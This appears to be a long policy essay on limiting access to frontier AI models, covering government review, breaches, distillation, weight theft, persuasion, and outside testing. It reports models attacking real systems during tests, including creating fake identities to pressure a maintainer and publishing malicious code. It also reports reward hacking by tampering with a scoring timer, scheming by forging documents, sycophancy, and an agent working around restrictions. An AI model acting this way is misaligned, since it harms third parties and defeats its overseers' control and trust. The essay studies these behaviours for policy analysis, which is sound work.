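The testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI gave those companies' models a government reviewer, while the September request took one away from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The same administration did both within five months, so whether state control improves scrutiny depends on whether the state is adding reviewers or removing them.

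Suppose American and British testers each have an independent 30% chance of finding a particular fault. If both test the model, there is a 51% chance that at least one of them will find it. If the Americans keep the British out, the chance falls to 30%.

A rule that the US must go first can have the same effect as a rule that only the US may test. If American officials take 30 days and the British need another 20 business days, a developer waits almost two months to hear from both. A company under pressure to release will be tempted to launch as soon as the first review ends. The two teams could avoid most of this delay by testing at the same time, or the Americans could take a week to look for flaws in their own systems before letting the British start.

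A second government can also check the first. If US officials let their opinion of a company decide whether its model is approved, the public can compare that decision with British test results. Britain's AI Security Institute does publish unwelcome findings. On September 28, it reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

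Excluding allies may also weaken the American government's position, because a country that stops using American models has less need to follow American rules about them. RUSI argues that the June restrictions encouraged other countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

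### Secret rules and selected companies

Agencies finished the voluntary framework on August 1. Three days later, officials reviewed it in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it, and in September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked in a letter for its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, cited a report that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions, though Fortune's sources said some smaller companies attended the August meeting. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic questions that remained open, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with other governments.

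Officials have good reasons to keep the tests secret. If the tests were public, a developer could train its next model on them, and a foreign government would learn which abilities worry the United States most. But these reasons don't apply to deadlines, the criteria for choosing partners, or how a company can appeal. RUSI contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, whose published articles specify when European officials may demand information or evaluate a model. However, companies are reluctant to open their models to these officials because the same body also regulates them.

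It can also make sense to brief large companies first, because very few others build models near the threshold. But this can leave the others uninformed. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry that companies might not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. A government should especially want to hear from a small developer whose next model turns out to be unexpectedly good at hacking.

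The framework also does little to keep abilities from adversaries who build their own models. It leaves out open models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying it was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Government control, like a company's access list, only delays such adversaries.

### The government as customer and gatekeeper

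US agencies want to use the models whose release they are reviewing. The NSA was already using Mythos Preview in April, and under the June order its director decides which models the government may see first. An agency with a month's head start on a powerful hacking model could spend the time fixing American systems. It could also look for flaws in other countries' systems and keep them secret, and would then prefer that few others had the model. The order's purpose is defensive, but without published rules outsiders can't tell how agencies use the time.

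A government that both buys AI models and controls their release can use either role to put pressure on a company. When the Commerce Department withdrew Fable 5, Anthropic was already suing the government for designating it a supply chain risk after a dispute about military uses of its models. RUSI argues that a company in this position has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access, and that without a common standard each company has to negotiate alone. It adds that Trump has favoured having the government buy stakes in AI companies. The government would then profit from the success of some companies while deciding when their competitors could release models.

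Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute suspected that hostility to Anthropic was behind the June controls, as quoted in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). The later limits on GPT-5.6 Sol are some evidence against this, because OpenAI had no comparable conflict with the administration. But OpenAI could negotiate before its launch, while Anthropic got a letter that took effect immediately. Both facts are consistent with either improvisation or retaliation, and nobody can tell which it was without the government's reasoning in writing.

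Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop an attempt to require permits without authority from Congress. The administration has mostly avoided such a court challenge. It used existing export-control powers against Anthropic, and a company that agrees to a request, as OpenAI did, has no order to challenge. The June order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

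The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write the government's power to decide who gets access into law, with mandatory disclosure, review by judges and perhaps a way for Congress to override a decision. Disclosure could be delayed or partial where it would reveal a working attack, and a judge could read the evidence in private. Under such a law, Anthropic could have asked a court in June to make the Commerce Department explain why Fable 5 was more dangerous than the public models that could do the same work.

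## Whether access limits stop misuse, theft and manipulation

An access list has to keep out people who aren't on it, whether a company or a government draws it up. Anthropic's list for Mythos Preview failed to do this on April 7, 2026, the day the company announced the model, when members of a private online forum started using it without permission.

### The Mythos breach

Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later, on April 21. One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the group found the model by combining this person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof of its access. Bloomberg's source said the members had used Mythos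 Preview regularly, though not for hacking, and could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic said it was investigating unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Its August risk report gave more detail about what was probably the same breach, since the timing and the contractors match. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an outside tip in April led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling firms who had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had taken weights or customer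 data.

The breach is evidence against the claim that a short list of users makes intruders easy to notice, because Anthropic needed an outside tip to find this group. The intruders had reportedly avoided hacking tasks so as not to attract attention, which would have left a misuse filter with little to flag. The quick containment, however, supports Shevlane's case for keeping a model on the developer's computers.

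The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) attributed the breach to the gap between Anthropic's controls and a vendor's. David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was "bound to happen". He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and a leak becomes more likely as more people have access. Lindner also concluded that China must already have broken in, but he was guessing. If a group of hobbyists can get in, a spy agency probably can too, but that doesn't mean one has.

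But the intruders didn't come through any of the partner companies Lindner was counting. AI companies also pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the replies, and Anthropic had given little attention to the risk from this group. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people used its rating platforms while its filters against biological weapons were off by mistake. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording the exchanges the filters would have flagged. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic admitted that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for.

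These 50,000 people outnumbered Glasswing's potential users by about ten to one. Most of them may never have had access to Mythos Preview, but a developer that counts only its customers will badly underestimate how many people can talk to its models.

Although 50,000 poorly vetted people used models without these filters for eleven months, the mistake apparently did little harm. Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors and its own staff had typed on the platforms during that time. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse and no attempt to build a weapon. Attackers may be rarer among contractors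 than advocates of strict vetting fear, or they may not have known the filters were missing.

### Evidence that restriction reduces misuse

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) offers some evidence that restricting access works. The misuse cases it describes, from December 2025 to August 2026, all involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos. However, Anthropic attributes this to its safeguards, not to its access list.

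That explanation is plausible for Fable, which the public could use for much of the summer. For Mythos, the effect of the access list is hard to separate from the effect of having few users. If one user in 10,000 misuses a model badly enough to appear in such a report, a model with 5,000 users would probably have no cases even without vetting. The report also covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, and Anthropic had missed the April intruders until someone told the company about them.

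The access list has probably kept out many ordinary criminals, who had other models to use and little reason to spend weeks trying to get access to Mythos. A few curious people who wanted this particular model still got in.

### Approved testers and unapproved attacks

Vetting assesses people, so it offers little protection when a model does something its user never intended. In 2026, models attacked real targets during tests at two organisations that developers had good reason to include on their access lists.

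In late July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running seven models on simulated computer networks, with the task of breaking in and finding a hidden piece of data. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

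Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures shouldn't be read as rates of misbehaviour, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, in which later runs found and reused accounts left by an earlier one. According to OpenAI (2026), Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

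In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but the maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

On July 28, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI was lucky that its general security monitoring caught this, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the tests.

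At Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, similar behaviour went unnoticed for much longer. Models in its tests were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. After OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

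In one of the three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran. OpenAI also learned from Irregular that one of its models had broken into a real website because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that this case closely resembled one of Anthropic's.

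It is unclear how much the models are to blame for this. Anthropic at first described its incidents as mainly an operational failure, because it had told the models that everything they saw was a simulation. But Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, whereas an unreleased research model stopped. A month after its first account, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

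Stricter vetting of AISI or Irregular would have prevented none of these incidents. Anthropic thinks the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour at Irregular, so the risk came from the absence of those safeguards, which is also what makes a tester's access valuable. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, a low rate that can still produce incidents when an evaluator runs a test many thousands of times.

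Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions. Testers should now run the model in an isolated environment, with no internet access unless the test needs it, and check the isolation before each evaluation. They should make sure the task is solvable, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the rules. They should also tell the model what it may not do and watch each run with an automated monitor that can stop the run. The testers operate this monitor themselves, so the developer doesn't have to see the test questions.

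CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular considers internet access necessary for a full test of a model's hacking ability. An evaluator who isolates a model from the internet may therefore underestimate how dangerous it is.

Admitting fewer outside testers in response to these incidents wouldn't remove the danger, because the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own tests. The approved customers may be a bigger concern. They also use Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards, and at the end of August Anthropic was still writing comparable rules for them. A bank that lets the model work on its network overnight could have the same kind of accident as AISI, with less experience of what to look for.

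### Copying a model through false accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models on an industrial scale. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

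Anthropic already limited access by not selling Claude in China, but these companies got around the limit through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller opened another. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

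The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, no more than a busy programmer might have. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of variations on the same prompt. If the distillers had been limited to 25 approved users at one organisation, each would have had to send about 640,000 requests, far too many to hide. The campaigns got past ordinary sign-up checks, so they aren't evidence of how well a stricter list would have worked.

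Anthropic's evidence comes from its own records. It cites network addresses, account data and confirmation from industry partners. The three companies had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. OpenAI made a similar claim to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported. The campaigns probably happened, but it is harder to say how much the companies' models gained from them, because distillers also do their own research.

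Measures against distillation can make outside scrutiny harder. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited the accounts it offers for education, security research and startups, so it tightened the checks on all three. Academics who want to test a model use some of the same types of account, so they now face the stricter checks too.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who steals a model's weights doesn't need an account to use it. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic could not yet protect their most advanced models from the best government hackers. Security assessments put both companies at or below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), which summarised the findings. A company at level 3 should keep out criminals, but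 only levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop states.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully" at level 3. Anthropic disputed the assessments, objecting that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). That objection is fair, and Anthropic could remove it by giving an independent reviewer access.

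Anthropic's own statements still support the main finding. In its August risk report, it said its security could not handle sophisticated insiders, or states using chains of previously unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer met that bar. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had already described the protections for the model's weights as measures against non-state attackers. That month it also narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered any sophisticated insiders, according to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Previously, the standard had left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

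A list of approved users affects some kinds of theft much more than others:

| Kind of theft | What the thief needs | Effect of a list of approved users |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A very large number of answers | Makes them harder to collect unnoticed |
| Use of a stolen login | One approved person's account | Leaves fewer accounts to steal, but each may open a model with weaker safeguards |
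| Break-in at the developer | A way into the computers that hold the weights | Almost none |
| Theft by an employee | A job with access to the weights | None, unless the developer also restricts its staff |

Developers have other ways to protect the weights. Since April, Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold the weights, and has set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Rosen wants companies to go further and isolate their systems from outside networks, secure their supply chains and restrict what employees can see. These measures would slow research, which helps explain why companies haven't fully adopted them.

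The assessments describe how exposed the companies are to theft, but they aren't evidence that a state has stolen a model. A state that did steal one could use it against hospitals and small companies that were never given access to it. The argument that restriction gives defenders a head start therefore depends on security that both companies apparently still lack. The argument is stronger for ordinary criminals, because level 3 security is roughly adequate against them.

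### Limiting whom an AI can talk to

Manipulation is the oldest of the three reasons for limiting an AI's contacts. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considered an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Its keepers could isolate it physically and restrict how it communicates. But someone would still have to read its answers, and a system much cleverer than its readers might persuade them to release it or further its goals in some other way. The paper concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

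In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used a role-playing game to test whether an AI could persuade its guard to release it. He played the AI, a volunteer played the guard, and they communicated only by text. The guards in his first two games both let him out. Yudkowsky did not publish the conversations, so nobody else can examine what persuaded them. Two volunteers in a game are weak evidence about how professionals would guard a real system, but the games at least made it harder to assume that a determined person could keep saying no.

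An access list applies part of this idea by limiting who can question a model, but a model with internet access can also contact people first. During AISI's test, Mythos 5 used its internet access to research the open-source project's maintainers, created several fake identities to pressure one of them to accept its code, and sent messages and files to others. None of these people had asked to talk to a model, so Anthropic's access list did not protect them. A developer that wants to protect people from manipulation has to control whom the model can contact as well as who can contact it.

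### What the persuasion experiments measured

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, so its influence was not limited to survey answers.

Covert persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

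The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as working without the person's full awareness, so the covert result is the more relevant one. That result is reassuring, but it may partly reflect how seldom people discuss economic policy with a chatbot. An average can also hide a few large effects. A shift of 1 point on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in 100 moved from one end to the other. The average matters most in an election, but when ten people at a company vote on whether to release a model, one person switching sides could change the decision.

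Neither experiment tested people who work with a model every day. An engineer at an AI company may use one for years and depend on it for their work. Many of their conversations are about the model itself, such as whether its code is safe or whether it needs wider permissions. Familiarity might make staff more trusting or teach them where the model tends to be wrong. Their training may also help, although Hackenburg and colleagues' debate champions were experts too.

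A developer could test whether staff approve more faulty work when a model exaggerates its own reliability. Staff who consented could work with the model for a few months, some of them using a version trained to exaggerate in this way, without knowing who had which version. The developer could then plant faults in the model's work and compare how often each group approved them.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

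Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, is the best-known example of an insider persuaded of something by a model. In the autumn of 2021 he began testing LaMDA, an unreleased Google language model, for hateful or discriminatory language, and he came to believe it was sentient. In April 2022 he sent executives a document arguing this, and Google rejected the claim after a review. Lemoine then sought a lawyer for LaMDA and complained about Google to the staff of a congressional committee. Google put him on leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules. He published an edited transcript of his conversations with the model, and Google dismissed him in July.

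Lemoine was probably misled. In the transcript, he tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know it is sentient, and asks if that is true. A system trained to continue a conversation plausibly will tend to agree. Nitasha Tiku, who reported the story for the Washington Post (*The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, 2022), asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, and it replied that it was a dialogue agent. Lemoine said this was because she had treated it like a robot, but if LaMDA's answers changed with the questioner's expectations, they were poor evidence of an inner life.

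A model can mislead someone without pursuing a goal. Nobody has shown that LaMDA was pursuing one when it agreed with Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who believed it was sentient, so it would be too strong to say that it manipulated him.

It is less clear that Google shut out a critic. Lemoine had months of access, and the company considered his claim. It acted against him after he took the claim outside the company, and any employer might discipline someone who published confidential material. But Google's rules left the public with Lemoine's edited transcript and Google's internal reviews, and outside researchers couldn't question the model themselves. Google opened a limited public trial of LaMDA in August, a month after dismissing him.

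Lemoine was probably wrong about the model, but he was right that outsiders needed a way to check. If a few hundred independent researchers had been able to use LaMDA in June, they could have repeated Tiku's test in an afternoon and seen how easily the answer changed. Their results would have helped Google too, since people who distrust a company have little reason to believe its claim that one of its own engineers is mistaken.

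### A small circle with great authority

Restricting access to a model can reduce the number of people it manipulates without reducing the most serious danger, because those who can still use it include the people who set its safeguards, decide what it may do inside the company and approve its release. If, for illustration, a model could persuade one person in 20 to trust it too much, it would mislead 50,000 of a million public users, most of whom could do little for it. Among 20 senior staff it would mislead only one, but that person might be able to grant it wider permissions.

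Companies already use models to help judge the risks models pose. Before Anthropic published its August risk report, it gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. The model noted its own conflict of interest and called the section it reviewed largely faithful, but it criticised one part as too reassuring and objected that Anthropic had removed an informative incident. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair.

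Nothing in that review looks like manipulation, and a second reader that can search a whole company's records in minutes is useful. But a model trying to gain its developer's trust might also offer a few reasonable criticisms, so readers can't tell from the review alone whether to trust it. The people who set the risk rating need some evidence that didn't come from the model.

The people who approve a release also need to judge independently of one another. Suppose three people must all approve it, and each has a 10% chance of being misled by the model. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all three are misled is 0.1%. If they all rely on the same summary written by the model, it could be close to 10%. A developer can keep its access list short and still reduce this danger by giving one of the three votes to someone who never talks to the model and works only from test results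 and logs.

When more people can talk to a model, it is also easier to recognise when one of them has been misled. Google could answer Lemoine by pointing out that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. The small team that tested Mythos Preview for its first 24 hours had far fewer colleagues to compare impressions with.

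## What outside testers find that developers miss

If restricting access reduces scrutiny, outsiders who are given access should find faults that the developer missed, or at least hadn't disclosed. Several cases from 2025 and 2026 allow us to check this. Some gave outsiders a few days with a model, while in the longest, METR, a non-profit research group, studied one company for eleven weeks.

### Fifteen days with o3

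In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. METR had spent 15 days testing earlier versions of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. OpenAI gave METR some of its own test results and helped interpret them, according to the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025).

METR found that o3 cheated in about 1% of its task attempts, getting a high score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. One task was to make a calculation on a graphics chip run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, the model tampered with the program that scored it, for instance by changing the timer so that its code seemed implausibly fast. METR didn't think o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk. It also saw no sign that the model was hiding its abilities, but warned that testers might not be able to detect this from the model's answers and would probably need to examine its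 internal reasoning.

In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably produce higher scores. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

OpenAI already knew about the general problem, having published research in March on reward hacking by its own reasoning models. METR measured the problem in a model that was about to go on sale. Once it was on sale, people with ordinary access could run similar tests. A writer for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, gave o3 another task from the same set, about training a model, and judged that it cheated in all 10 runs. The writer called this a lightweight evaluation, but that result would be unlikely if o3 cheated on the task less than three quarters of the time. A model that cheats in 1% of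 runs on average can still cheat nearly every time on particular tasks.

OpenAI gave METR deeper access to GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to o3. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether anything could have made the results misleading. This added access let METR give a tentative answer about hidden abilities in GPT-5, a question it had to leave open for o3.

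### An early version of Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research, a London organisation, tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer didn't intend. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave Apollo an early version. *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo's online list of findings, reports that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. The list doesn't state how long the test lasted.

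Apollo recommended against deploying the early version of the model, even inside the company, and Anthropic published that advice in its own report on the model. In the tests, the model had forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading programs, though Apollo doubted that any of these attempts would have worked.

Anthropic already knew the main cause. The early version was much too willing to follow harmful instructions, and most of Apollo's tests told it to pursue a goal at any cost. Anthropic had accidentally left out training examples meant to prevent such obedience. It fixed the mistake before release and judged from its own tests that the problem was largely gone, but it didn't repeat Apollo's exact tests on the final version.

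Apollo told Anthropic how serious a known fault could become, and gave the public a blunter assessment than the company might have given. But on launch day, readers had only Anthropic's word that the fix had worked. Having Apollo repeat the same tests would have been a simple way to check.

### Rivals as testers

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models, so the testers had somewhat more access than customers do. The companies published the results on August 27.

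Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated much more readily than Claude or o3 with simulated requests for help with drugs and weapons. It also found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most respects. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more errors. The Claude models were good at resisting attempts to extract their hidden instructions, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on some jailbreak tests.

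It's hard to tell how much of this each company already knew about its own model. OpenAI had been working on several of these weaknesses and said that GPT-5, which it released before the results came out, had improved on them. The exercise probably taught the companies more about their tests than about their models. A company that worries mainly about false answers sees a 70% refusal rate as caution, while one that wants its model to be useful sees it as a defect.

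Rivals make good testers in some ways. They have the skills and the computers, and Anthropic's praise of OpenAI's o3 is more credible because the two companies compete. But each company knew the other was about to publish too, which gave both a reason to soften their criticism. Each also has little incentive to draw attention to a danger that its own models share.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's 2026 study of Anthropic focused on the company more than any one model, and aimed to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took about six months of one person's time. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave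 it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It had their scores and could question the people who built them, but it couldn't prompt the models.

METR published its findings on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that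 this lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If these central figures are right, the pace would have risen by about 20% without AI instead of doubling. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be of little use for judging messier work.

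The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the study and hadn't seen the unredacted version. Based on the public version, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

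In August, Anthropic had given the public the more reassuring account that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. METR read the private version of the same risk report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speed-up of just below two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that the speed-up had plausibly exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

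"Not yet by a factor of 2" is a defensible description of 1.97, but few readers would guess from it how close the figure was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

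METR had also criticized an earlier version of this analysis, in Anthropic's February report. In May, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey with too few participants and questions that were too coarse.

In the August case, Anthropic knew nearly everything that METR found. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's work exposed a difference between what the company believed and what it had told the public, which access to public models alone would not have done. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone who looked only at the public models could believe that there had been one jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. The scores of the unreleased models made that view much harder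 to hold.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. In return, METR could say that Anthropic had used this right and whether its findings depended on the missing material. At the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

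Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better argument than ordinary commercial secrecy, because anyone worried by METR's findings should not want every other company to learn how to go equally fast. But the same cuts protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell which passages it removed for which reason. Mowshowitz notes that they included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which is relevant to whether the acceleration will continue. He would have preferred fewer cuts but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all. He is probably right, since a company that expected METR to publish its training data and forecasts would not have let METR in.

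METR has worked under lighter redaction. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. That study looked at whether AI agents inside the companies might go rogue, and information about that is worth less to a competitor than data on how fast a company's research is moving and why.

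On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee on business and science in Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the cuts made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026).

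Giving a parliamentary committee a confidential copy would largely address Anthropic's stated reason, because the committee isn't building a model, but it would create another place from which the material could leak. In the meantime, the public must rely on METR's reputation and Anthropic's agreement with the finding. A company's agreement with an uncomfortable finding is decent evidence, but slightly weaker when the company is preparing to sell shares and some investors will welcome news of how fast it is moving.

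### What ordinary use revealed

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, praised bad ideas and encouraged users who were angry or acting on impulse. Users began posting examples almost at once, and on April 28 OpenAI started to withdraw the update.

OpenAI later explained that the update had done well in automated tests and that a small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide a launch measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the test results and user data and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The flattery came partly from a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

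The selected testers had noticed the problem but could not stop the launch, so giving them more access to the model would have made no difference. OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block its launch even when its metrics are good, to test specifically for flattery, and to let some users try a model and comment before its launch.

The trial users liked the update, and a person who is told that their business plan is brilliant may have no complaint. The fault becomes obvious when thousands of people compare their conversations and find that the model calls everyone's plan brilliant. That requires many users who are allowed to publish what the model told them, and a confidentiality agreement could forbid this.

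*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on July 20, 2026, describes unwanted behaviour in an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour, and the company learned of it from limited, monitored use by its own staff. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Sometimes each step looked acceptable and only the whole sequence was a problem.

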